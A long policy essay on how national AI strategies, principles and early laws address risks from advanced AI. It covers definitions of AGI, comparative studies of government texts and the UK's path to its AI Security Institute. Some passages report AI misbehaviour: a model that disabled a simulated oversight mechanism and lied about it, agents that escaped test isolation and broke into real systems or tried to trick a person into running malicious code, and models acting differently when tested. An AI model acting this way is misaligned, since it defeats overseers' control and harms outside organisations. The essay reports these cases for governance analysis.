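# How national AI strategies, principles and early AI laws can cover risks from advanced AI

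## What do AI strategies, principles and laws do, and what does advanced AI add?

Governments deal with artificial intelligence (AI) through three main kinds of text. A national AI strategy sets out a government's goals, spending and responsibilities. AI principles are short, usually non-binding statements of how people should develop and use the technology. An AI law creates duties that a regulator or court can enforce. Officials write all three while the technology is still changing, so some of the systems they will have to cover do not exist yet. This difficulty is greatest for advanced AI, which means systems at or beyond the level of today's most capable general-purpose models.

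### What each kind of text can do

A strategy works mainly inside government. A cabinet can use one to fund research, assign a ministry to follow AI progress, or set up an office that tests models. It cannot use one to make a company test a model before release, and the next cabinet can usually drop the strategy without asking parliament. The money also does not necessarily go to safety. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places, including the European Union (EU), that host no developer of the most capable models. It notes that much domestic AI policy in these places aims at a share of the benefits: access to computing power, skills, tools in local languages and support for industry.

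Principles work by shaping expectations. Once several governments agree that developers should assess a model's risks before release, companies and officials share a common vocabulary, and later drafters can build on the text. Regulators can't fine a company for ignoring principles, but Schwab and colleagues cite some practitioners who expect voluntary commitments to develop into common testing methods and market expectations that function much like regulation.

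Only a law can make tests and incident reports compulsory, attach penalties, and give an agency the power to demand documents. But legislators have to define exactly what the law covers. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review published by the Institute for Law & AI, explains that statutory definitions set both the scope of a law and the authority of the agency that enforces it. An official who finds a dangerous system outside the definition may have no power to act. Judges in many jurisdictions also read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, so they could interpret a phrase such as "frontier AI" in a statute in a way specialists did not intend.

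Most of what governments have written on general-purpose AI is not legally binding. Schwab and colleagues searched twenty jurisdictions for provisions on four areas: assessment of large-scale risks, evaluation of models, prohibitions, and reporting of serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Careful definitions tended to appear in guidance and strategies, where precision has the least effect. The share of provisions that are binding is a rough measure, since one strict article can matter more than a dozen recommendations. It is perhaps more revealing that none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

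### What the terms mean, and why people dispute them

The regulatory concept of a general-purpose AI model comes from the EU's AI Act of 2024. It refers to a model that shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into a variety of other systems. A model is the trained program, and a system is the model together with the components that make it usable, such as a chat window.

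This difference between model and system is the main thing advanced AI adds to the drafter's task. A regulator of medical devices or credit scoring can assess whether one use is safe. A general-purpose model acquires its capabilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them, so inspecting any single product may not reveal a dangerous capability. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions addressed what a person does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Prohibitions on what people do can be enforced only after the harm has occurred. Most governments also have limited reach, because companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, and other states can neither license nor tax those companies.

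A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model that qualifies this year may not qualify in two years. A 2025 California law defines the term by the amount of computation used in training, which makes it enforceable but ties it to a fixed threshold.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most disputed of the terms. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment prepared with the help of more than 100 experts, defines it as a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Others define it differently. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to settle the definition in *A Definition of AGI*, which had more than thirty signatories, including Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, but the dispute continued. According to *Definitional alignment before capability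 alignment* (2026), leading developers each circulate a working definition that suits their own plans and account of the risks, and more evidence about what the systems can do will not resolve the disagreement. The paper gives the example of a 2023 dispute over whether an early frontier model showed "sparks" of AGI, in which the parties largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) goes further and calls the companies' definitions political instruments.

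The definition of AGI changes the advice that governments get. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes policy wargames held in 2024 where participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The same review notes that a system well short of general intelligence could still be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology. This is a good reason to keep the term out of the operative clauses of a law. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* makes a case for still using it in strategies and public debate, because several leading companies say AGI is their goal, and citizens who doubt that anyone will reach it soon can still hold them to account for pursuing it.

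Texts can use the same term with different meanings. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" for the effects of widespread AI use on society, such as changes in the labour market, while the EU AI Act uses it for the dangers of the most capable models. An official who copies a sentence from one text into another can change its meaning without noticing.

### The risks, beside the harms of systems already in use

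Misuse is the best documented of the risks from advanced AI. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyber operations, and that in one competition an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates evidence and severity separately for each type of risk, and finds strong evidence of cyberattacks and fraud.

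Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, restrict or stop an AI system. For a long time, most of the evidence on it came from laboratories. Bengio and colleagues describe one experiment in which researchers told a model to achieve a goal "at all costs". The model disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when questioned, produced false statements about what it had done.

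Less attention has gone to concentration of power, the risk that a few companies or officials could gain control that nobody else can check. India's technology minister names it in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but the chapter on risks has no section about it. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the number of developers small. A government that uses AI to analyse large amounts of data for better administration could also use the same tool for surveillance.

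Large-scale disruption covers shocks to work and institutions. Early evidence in the report showed no effect on overall employment, but signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

Present harms are the damage done by AI systems already in use, such as algorithmic discrimination, breaches of privacy, fraud, and sexual images of people who never consented to them. These harms appear to be growing. The AI Incident Database, a public register, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, although Schwab and colleagues warn that such registers give an incomplete picture. Present harms also partly overlap with the risks from advanced AI. Whether a model can produce sexual imagery of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, so a duty on the developer would address a harm that is happening now and could also cover a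 more capable successor.

### Three things that "long-term" runs together

Officials and researchers often sort these problems into "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, compared how various authors used the two words and found that they mixed questions about time (how advanced the AI is and how far into the future its effects reach) with questions about how extreme the harm would be and how certain anyone can be about it.

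The answers can vary independently. A current system can have a long-term effect, as when an algorithm already in use treats a group of people unfairly and entrenches an inequality for decades. A catastrophe could in principle come soon and still be uncertain. Prunkl and Whittlestone show how confusing these questions derails arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case never depended on an early date. The real disagreement was about whether work on the problem today was important and likely to succeed.

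Separating timing from probability and severity matters to drafters because risk is usually defined as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Timing is not part of that definition, though it affects how much time there is to prepare. AI-enabled fraud is certain, since it already happens, but a single case harms a limited number of people. Some experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite consider human extinction from loss of control plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Calling this risk "long-term" and deferring it addresses its timing but not its probability or severity.

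### The incidents of 2026

Events between July and September 2026 cast doubt even on the answer about timing. In July OpenAI disclosed that during internal evaluations several of its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and had compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic identified three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real organizations during cybersecurity tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a public body that tests advanced models, recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents across ten evaluation runs. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one action was an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code. According to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of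 their own AI*, it emerged in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian national healthcare database during a research task.

The incidents had different causes. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security company Forescout distinguishes cases in which models exploited weaknesses to escape isolation from cases in which configuration errors left a route to the internet open. In the configuration cases, the testers had told the models that they were working inside a simulation. Compared with an escape, such a case points more to the testers' failure to secure the test and less to a tendency in the model to evade its overseers. Bengio and colleagues list both that tendency and poor security as ingredients of a loss of control, along with sufficient capability.

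None of these incidents was loss of control as their report defines it, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. The report, with evidence up to December 2025, judged that systems at that time lacked the capabilities for it. The incidents show that unauthorized action by AI agents has already had victims outside the laboratory, so a law drafted now has to deal with it as a present harm. They do not establish that the severe scenarios are likely.

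### Why early wording matters

Drafters who wait for such evidence face a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid a technology's unwanted effects, people must know about them while they can still change the technology, which is seldom possible. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," Collingridge wrote (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, attributes this later difficulty to entrenchment, in which applications and structures that are hard to alter grow up around the technology.

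The Collingridge dilemma does not by itself favour early rules, because early rules rest on poor information. Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that people can correct later. This is why his work still draws interest, and Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, reread it in light of current debates about responsible innovation. AI laws are hard to correct later because legal wording, like technology, becomes entrenched.

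Schwab and colleagues describe several of the jurisdictions they study as regional rule-makers whose instruments neighbours copy, so a definition that leaves out general-purpose models can spread well beyond the country that wrote it. Four in five of the public bodies in the study still work under mandates written before general-purpose AI became a regulatory category, and duties to report incidents run through channels set up for other purposes. These channels mostly reach firms that use AI, because the bodies already supervised those firms. Budgets probably follow mandates, since an agency responsible for product safety hires product inspectors and asks for money to pay them. This is an inference, because the study maps provisions and institutions, not spending.

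Older technology laws also contain wording that failed its purpose. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* calls this problem "governance misspecification", in which the term drafters choose to stand in for their goal doesn't match it, either from the start or because the technology later changes. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", initially setting the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade while the controls became steadily less effective. The Outer Space Treaty of the late 1960s banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", which left a loophole for the Soviet Union's fractional orbital bombardment system because it could carry nuclear weapons through space without placing them in orbit. No single government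 could rewrite the treaty the way American officials revised their threshold.

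## What have governments written about advanced AI so far?

Since at least 2016, governments have written about AI that could surpass people, but their texts differ greatly in what action, if any, they call for. These texts cover advanced AI at three levels. A mention only names the systems or their risks. A commitment gives someone a task, such as testing models or funding research on how to control them. Coverage without a mention occurs when a provision applies to advanced systems but doesn't use a term such as AGI or superintelligence. One example is a rule that operators must be able to shut down any AI system.

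A word search easily finds explicit mentions of advanced AI, but it can miss commitments that use unfamiliar terms, and it usually misses provisions that cover advanced AI without mentioning it. These gaps matter for the comparative studies discussed below.

### The United States and China, 2016 and 2017

In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report surveyed the state of AI and recommended actions to federal agencies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the control of highly capable AI, reproduced the report's passage on superintelligence in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The passage begins with a "dystopian vision" in which machines exceed human understanding and control, and people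 at best lose control of their destiny and at worst die out. It then describes the more hopeful view of many researchers, who expected intelligent systems to work as helpers, trainers and teammates. The council's Committee on Technology judged that fears of superintelligence, which it saw as a matter for the distant future, should have "little impact on current policy".

The committee agreed with industry experts that general AI was at least decades away, but it held that the government should adopt almost the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not fears about it were justified. It thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible and to invest in research on the longer term. This is an early version of the case for no-regret measures, which are worth taking whether or not advanced AI arrives soon.

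The argument holds only to the extent that the two sets of policies coincide, and the government's own research plan suggests that they did not coincide completely. The plan, which the NSTC published alongside the report, has a short passage on long-term safety. It calls for research on systems that might one day rewrite their own software, including ways to confine such a system while people evaluate it. The AI products of 2016 gave little reason for that work. The main report, though it advised policymakers to give superintelligence little weight, also asked officials to watch for milestones in AI and to keep senior leaders informed.

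*White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016) objected to a passage in the report that likened the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing. Hibbard suggested that a better comparison was the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He conceded that the report attributed the mobile computing comparison to "many" people, and he suspected that its writers knew it was too modest and wanted to avoid alarming the public. He offered no evidence about their motives. But his objection exposes a weakness in the committee's reasoning, because if the possible effects are that large, even a small difference between the two sets of policies could matter a great deal.

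China's State Council issued its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017. Most of the plan concerns research and industry, with the aim of making China a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its goals for 2025 included the country's first AI laws and ethical norms, and some capacity to assess and control AI safety. Officials were to focus on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term, and to keep AI development safe and controllable.

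The plan mostly covers advanced AI without mentioning it. The duty to keep AI "controllable" applies to very capable systems as much as to simple ones, and the deadline made it more than an aspiration. But the plan addressed officials, and it didn't specify what controlling a much more capable system would require.

### How the EU's expert group treated longer-term concerns

In 2018, the European Commission appointed a group of 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society to write ethics guidelines for AI. The group's December 2018 draft had a subsection on "potential longer-term concerns", which listed three kinds of future system: AI with conscious experience, artificial moral agents, and AGI that repeatedly improves itself without supervision. The group acknowledged that these seemed to belong to the very distant future, but argued that a risk-based approach should keep them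 in view because the harm could be very high, even though the probability might be very small. The group also said that the subsection had been highly controversial among its members, and it asked the public for comments.

The final text of April 2019 kept a short passage on longer-term concerns but moved the mention of these systems to a footnote. The footnote lists AGI, artificial consciousness and superintelligence among the examples that some people give but many others consider unrealistic. The group also dropped the explicit comparison of a small probability with a very high harm, and wrote instead that the high impact of these concerns, together with the uncertainty about them, calls for regular assessments.

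Both versions of the guidelines were voluntary. The draft had the advantage of giving a reason that a policymaker could examine and reject. The final version instead proposed assessments, which is closer to a commitment, but it didn't specify who would carry them out or when.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, criticised the final text in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* when it appeared. He and a colleague had drawn up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. According to Metzinger, the chair asked whether the group could drop the word "non-negotiable", and then industry representatives and members who wanted a positive vision pressed for the removal of the red lines themselves. The December draft already used the replacement phrase, "critical concerns", so much of this dispute came before the public consultation. Metzinger wrote that the guidelines ignored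 long-term risks, but he also thought they were the best text of their kind in the world at that time.

This account comes from one participant, who lost the argument. It fits the controversy acknowledged in the draft, but it doesn't show that industry was the reason the examples moved to a footnote. Some members may simply have found the scenarios implausible, as the footnote indicates.

In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted AI principles that avoided this dispute. The safety principle requires AI systems to work properly throughout their lifecycle, in normal use and in foreseeable misuse, without posing unreasonable risks. It applies regardless of how capable a system is.

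### From Bletchley to the American action plan

The UK's 2021 AI strategy mentioned the risk of AGI whose goals conflict with those of people, but international texts addressed the subject seriously only after chatbots made general-purpose models familiar. In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. It defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, together with some narrow systems that could cause comparable harm. Because the definition compares each model with current ones, it also covers models built later.

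The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and mentioned problems of control. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in their own countries, including tools for testing safety where appropriate. These commitments are loose, since each government decides for itself what to do.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after Bletchley, the follow-up process in Seoul added voluntary commitments by companies and cooperation between public institutions, but the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same month and directed it towards serious security risks. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that a government's signature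 on one declaration is a poor measure of international cooperation. Britain, for instance, refused to sign in Paris but kept its testing institute.

When the OECD revised its principles in May 2024, it added that mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", for people to override, repair or safely decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in an undesired way. This is the clearest example in the record of a provision that covers a risk from advanced AI without mentioning advanced AI. In a loss of control, people lack the means to correct and stop a system, and the provision calls for those means. It applies equally to a faulty warehouse robot, so a government can accept it even if it doubts AGI will ever exist. The words "as appropriate" weaken the provision because they leave governments and companies to decide when such mechanisms are necessary. The provision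 also can't establish whether an override would work on a system that resists correction.

Chinese officials used more explicit language. In September 2024, a national standards committee under the country's internet regulator published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. Version 2.0, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties, but China also has binding rules. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, these mainly cover AI services offered to the public, with duties on training data, security assessment, content and labelling.

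A government's commitments on AI can change quickly, as they did in the United States. A 2023 executive order directed federal agencies to act on AI safety and security, among other subjects. The next administration revoked it in January 2025 and ordered a new plan centred on American leadership and removing barriers to AI development. The resulting *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, contains more than 90 actions, mostly on innovation, infrastructure, government adoption of AI and international policy.

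The plan nevertheless directs a federal centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons, and calls for research on how to understand and control AI systems. These tasks are more specific than anything the 2016 report recommended on superintelligence, although the plan's tone is much less cautious.

Some governments have also passed laws. The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, with further duties for models that pose systemic risk. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets safety duties for "high-performance" AI, defined partly by the computation used in training. Other countries have used lighter measures. India's guidelines of November 2025 propose an AI safety institute and a database of incidents, and Singapore issued a voluntary framework for AI agents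 in January 2026. Prabhakar and colleagues add that a country without a document on agents may still govern them through general duties on risk, cybersecurity or human oversight.

### What the word counts found

Researchers began to measure this coverage in 2018, when Zeng, Lu and Huangfu compared 27 sets of AI principles in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*. Thirteen came from universities, non-profits and similar bodies, ten from companies and four from public bodies, including a Japanese ministry and the British House of Lords. The researchers chose keywords for ten topics, such as privacy, fairness and safety. AGI and superintelligence together made up one of the ten.

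A plain keyword search would miss related words, so they used word2vec, which represents words as lists of numbers and places words with similar uses close together. For each keyword, they added the closest words to the list in order, stopping at the first whose meaning was clearly too far from the keyword's. For "fairness", for example, they added "unfair" and "unfairness". A set of principles counted as covering a topic if any word on that topic's list appeared at least once.

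Most of the sets of principles did not cover AGI or superintelligence. Zeng and colleagues recommended long-term planning for both so that people could prepare for potential risks. They also cautioned that a missing topic may reflect a choice of emphasis and doesn't necessarily mean the writers never considered it. The software company SAP, for instance, covered safety and privacy at length in its principles but left out AGI.

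The study is good evidence about mentions but weaker evidence about the other two levels. A single passing use of "superintelligence" would count as coverage. Zeng and colleagues listed "controllable" and "human control" as keywords for safety, so a principle that people must keep control of every AI system would add nothing to the score for AGI. The OECD's later provision on overriding and decommissioning systems would not count as attention to advanced AI either. The sample also had few government texts and predates both the final EU guidelines and the OECD principles.

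*AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025), a more recent working paper from the Athens University of Economics and Business, examined documents from eleven countries, the EU and several other international bodies. It reported that none of the countries' official AI documents it examined addressed AGI. It suggested that lawmakers may think existing laws are adequate, or that special laws will become necessary only once someone has built AGI.

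The claim is too broad if it refers to government writing in general. The British strategy of 2021 mentions AGI, as does the final text of the EU expert group, though only in a footnote. The American report of 2016 discussed general AI and superintelligence. None of these is in the paper's sample, which was chosen partly because the documents were freely available online. The sample instead includes two more recent British texts, a plan for AI opportunities and a bill that had not passed, and two American memoranda on how federal agencies should use and buy AI. A procurement memorandum is unlikely to set out a government's view of AGI, and the American AI Action Plan appeared two months after the paper.

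There are also doubts about the search itself. Koundouri and colleagues measured how often ten keywords occurred, including "risk", "safe", "ethic" and "liability", but AGI was not among them, and their method section describes no separate search for it. The word counts leave out one of the eleven countries, Russia. All the nonzero percentages for China are multiples of about 0.046, which implies a text of roughly 2,200 words, probably just one of the four sets of Chinese rules in the paper's appendix. Koundouri and colleagues acknowledge that they had no consistent definition of AGI, which makes it hard to tell whether current policies address it adequately.

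It is more plausible that the AI laws and guidance in this sample did not use the term. The paper's two explanations still leave out an obvious third, that drafters use other terms for advanced systems. The sample includes the EU AI Act, which the paper notes has requirements for general-purpose models.

Koundouri and colleagues collected 1,639 papers on AI law and 1,015 on AGI and found that the literature on AI law was growing faster. They took this as a hopeful sign that governments will be able to cope. But growth in the number of papers shows little about what the laws contain, and many of the papers on AI law presumably deal with present harms.

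### Why the choice of document matters

Better-designed comparisons also face the problem of which document represents a country. Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures* (LSE Business Review), compared the latest national AI strategies of 56 countries and scored each on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They analysed each text as a whole instead of counting keywords, so two strategies could be rated similar even if they used different words.

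They built two measures from these scores. One shows whether a strategy leans towards ethics and regulation or towards growth and innovation, and the other shows how much it stresses practical delivery, for example through public services and data infrastructure. The strategies fell into four groups, which did not match the familiar division into American, European and Chinese models. The American strategy was grouped with those of Bangladesh and Brazil, China's was grouped with India's and Japan's, and those of EU members were spread over several groups.

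None of the eight themes covers safety or advanced AI, so the study can't show how many strategies address either. A strategy with an entire chapter on loss of control might score highly on regulation, and so might one that deals only with data protection. The results also depend on which documents are chosen. Antoine and Chalmers used the Action Plan of 2025 for the United States and note that the narrower legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have placed the country elsewhere on their map. The Athens study depends even more on such choices, because it concludes that something is absent, and a single overlooked document can disprove that.

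### A scale for adaptive governance

Prabhakar and colleagues propose to solve this problem by assessing a government's whole portfolio of official texts as it stands on a stated date. The portfolio can include laws, strategies, guidance, budgets and the mandates of institutions. Evaluators list every document before scoring, so nobody can add a favourable one later to raise a weak score. The framework has 25 criteria in five categories, and each criterion divides into more specific questions scored from 1 to 5. The team developed it with eight jurisdictions in mind: China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU.

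Two of the questions directly concern advanced AI. One is whether a government has ways to adapt its rules as AI advances, and the other is whether its safety standards address the risks of advanced or general-purpose systems.

| Score | Adaptive governance | Coverage of advanced AI risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No mechanism for adaptation | No standard addresses the risks |
| 2 | Adaptation is possible but not clearly defined | The policy recognises the risks but has no concrete standard |
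| 3 | Some mechanisms respond to new information | A concrete standard covers some of the risks or systems |
| 4 | A clear process for reviewing and updating policy as AGI advances | Clear standards cover the main risks and state when they apply |
| 5 | A flexible framework with built-in, continuous learning and adjustment | Detailed, adaptable standards cover growth in capabilities, monitoring and review |

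The second scale matches the three levels of coverage well. A bare mention, such as the sentence on AGI in the 2021 British strategy, would earn a 2 if the portfolio contained nothing else on the subject. A higher score requires a concrete standard. Prabhakar and colleagues state that a policy can earn credit without using terms such as AGI or frontier AI if its operative provisions cover the relevant systems and risks.

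They are less consistent about adaptive governance. The question refers to AI technology, "particularly AGI", and a score of 4 requires a review process that responds to advances in AGI. According to Koundouri and colleagues, Russia's national AI strategy must be reviewed every three years. A strict evaluator might give this a 3 because the requirement is general, while a lenient one might give it a 4 because a regular review would cover advances in AGI. Another criterion, on technological change, also covers regular reviews and updates. The two criteria are meant to be separate to reduce double counting, but the same review clause could easily affect both.

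The framework improves on earlier studies in how it handles missing provisions. An evaluator can give a score of 1 only if a documented search supports the conclusion that no provision exists. If the search is inconclusive, for instance because a text is unavailable in a language the evaluator can read reliably, the question is marked "not scorable" and left out of the average. Under this rule, the Athens study would have had to record a search for AGI before reporting that the subject was absent.

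Nobody has yet published scores for a whole portfolio under this framework. Its only worked example covers legal force. If each portfolio contained only the text named here, the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each receive a 5 as binding legislation, and Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework* would receive a 2 because it is voluntary. These scores do not measure adaptive governance or the quality of the rules, and Singapore's guidance may well describe good practice in more detail than a broadly worded law. The framework paper also notes that independent evaluators still have to test whether they reach similar scores.

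When full scores appear, readers will learn little about advanced AI from the totals. Under the default weights, adaptive governance makes up 2 percent of the overall score and coverage of advanced AI risks about 1.3 percent. A government that rose from the lowest to the highest step on both questions would gain only about 0.13 points on the five-point scale. Prabhakar and colleagues allow researchers studying advanced models to give more weight to testing, intervention and misuse, provided they declare their weights before scoring and also report the default result.

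## How can a strategy or a set of principles lead to action?

In its *National AI Strategy* (2021), the UK government wrote that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes it would bring to the country and the world. A non-aligned system is one whose goals conflict with those of people. The government's statement opens a short passage near the end of a plan that mostly concerns skills, data, investment and the spread of AI through the economy. The strategy attached several tasks to the statement, so readers can check what became of them.

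The Office for AI, a unit that served two ministries, was to coordinate work across government to assess long-term safety and risks. This would include examining the government's technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure. The government also promised to monitor AI progress more precisely and quickly. Central departments would work with the national security agencies to consider narrow and more general AI "as a top-level security issue". A summary of actions also included a plan to set up horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of change, within six months.

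Most of these tasks were hard to act on. The Office for AI had general responsibility for delivering the strategy, but the risk assessment was the only task that named it directly. Horizon scanning had a deadline but monitoring did not, and the passage gave no budget for any of this work. Officials made firmer commitments elsewhere in the strategy, including a white paper on AI regulation by early 2022. They also said that a named government centre would publish, within three months, a "roadmap" on checking whether AI systems are trustworthy.

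### From the strategy to the AI Security Institute

The firmer commitments led to results, though often late. The roadmap appeared in December 2021. The Ministry of Defence published its promised AI strategy in June 2022, about six months late, and the white paper followed in March 2023, a year late. The strategy never specified what its assessment of long-term risk should produce, so the results of that assessment are harder to identify.

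New developments then made the plan outdated, starting with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In spring 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the models behind such chatbots, and the investor Ian Hogarth became its chair. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May and hosted the Bletchley summit in November. He launched the AI Safety Institute there, and it took over from the taskforce.

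The institute advises government on the risks of advanced models. It examines, for example, whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, how well it acts without supervision, and how easily users can get around its safeguards. It is not a regulator. Companies give it access voluntarily, and the government has delayed a bill that could have changed this. The United States announced its own institute the same week as the summit, and Japan, Singapore and others followed.

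A new government published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* in January 2025. Its fifty recommendations, by the entrepreneur Matt Clifford, mostly concern growth. One of the most measurable was to expand the state's AI computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. The plan also advised the government to keep supporting the institute. A month later, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and would not focus on freedom of speech.

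| Step | What the 2021 strategy contributed | What later events contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap, defence strategy and white paper (2021–2023) | A named product and a deadline for each | Little, apart from delay |
| AI Safety Institute (2023) | A general promise to assess long-term risk and review technical expertise, but no testing body | ChatGPT, the prime minister's support, £100 million and a summit |
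| AI Opportunities Action Plan (January 2025) | An earlier version of the same growth aims | A change of government |
| New name and remit (February 2025) | The similar idea that general AI is a security issue | New ministers with their own priorities |

### Do strategies matter, or only crises and sponsors?

A sceptic could cite this record as evidence that strategies are mainly signals to investors, voters and other governments, and that new institutions appear only when an event shakes political leaders and one of them decides to act. The British strategy was openly meant in part as a signal, as the two ministers who signed its foreword wrote that it would "signal to the world" their intention to build a regulatory environment that favours innovation.

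The sceptic is largely right about timing and money. A government evidently does not need a sentence on AGI in its national strategy before it can set up a testing body. For about eighteen months after its strategy, Britain had no public body for testing advanced models. It then created one within a few months, although the strategy's passage on AGI had not changed. The United States had its own institute as soon as Britain did, even though officials in Washington had advised in 2016 that fears of superintelligence should have little impact on current policy.

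The event in 2023 was a successful product launch, however, rather than a crisis. The sceptical view also explains why the government provided money better than it explains how the government spent it. Leaders who were impressed by chatbots could have spent £100 million on subsidies or a new regulator. They chose a technical team inside government that measures what models can do, and Britain's 2021 strategy had already identified expertise and monitoring as weak points. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that policy proposals are developed first and adopted when a political opening comes, and the British case is consistent with this. But the similarity between the strategy and the institute is only circumstantial evidence that the strategy influenced the institute.

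The government later folded the Office for AI, which the strategy had made responsible for long-term risk, into a new technology department, and the office no longer exists under that name. The institute continued after the prime minister who launched it left office and the governing party changed in 2024. It had staff, a budget and test results that the next ministers could use. Although drafters can't produce a sponsor, they can have a workable provision ready for one and include the resources that help it survive the sponsor's departure.

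### Turning a sentence into a provision

A provision that officials can carry out names the risk, a responsible body, a task and a date. It also needs money and staff, published results, and a condition that triggers further action. Few texts have all of these. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of how to judge AI governance by its effects on people, reports that North Carolina's AI roadmap gives each of its 25 recommendations an owner and a date. The study still advises policymakers to tie each recommendation to something that can enforce it, such as a law or a budget line, and to say who may rely on it.

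"We take long-term risks seriously" could become the following provision in a British strategy written today. The figures are only illustrative.

1. The government will prepare for the risk that people can no longer reliably correct, restrict or stop an advanced AI system, and for the use of such systems in cyberattacks and biological attacks.
2. The technology secretary will answer to Parliament for this work, and the AI Security Institute will carry it out.
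3. The institute will test the most capable general-purpose models for their ability to break into computer systems, evade monitoring and do AI research without supervision.
4. It will complete the first tests within six months and repeat them every six months.
5. The department will reserve £10 million a year and forty technical posts for the tests until 2030.
6. The institute will publish its results within thirty days and give a parliamentary committee any details it withholds for security reasons.
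7. If an AI system gains unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, the technology secretary will tell Parliament within thirty days what the government will do, or why it will do nothing.

Clause 1 describes loss of control without mentioning AGI, so it applies even if nobody ever agrees that AGI has arrived. The UK government's 2023 paper *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* takes a similar approach. It argues that danger comes from what a model can do and how people use it, so a model could be disruptive without matching people at every task.

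Clause 2 separates the politician who must answer questions from the specialists who do the work, so that someone is still responsible for the risk if either role is reorganised. Clause 3 replaces "assess" with tests, so that it is clear whether the institute has done what the clause requires. The tests will be imperfect. The UK government listed limited evaluation tools and disagreement about how to measure progress among the barriers to monitoring, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave differently in real use.

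Auditors can check the deadlines and the budget in clauses 4 and 5. Publication lets outsiders compare one round of tests with the next and notice if the institute quietly stops. In 2021 the government promised regular quantitative indicators of the strategy's progress, but it tied them to AI's effects on the economy and society, not to the AGI passage.

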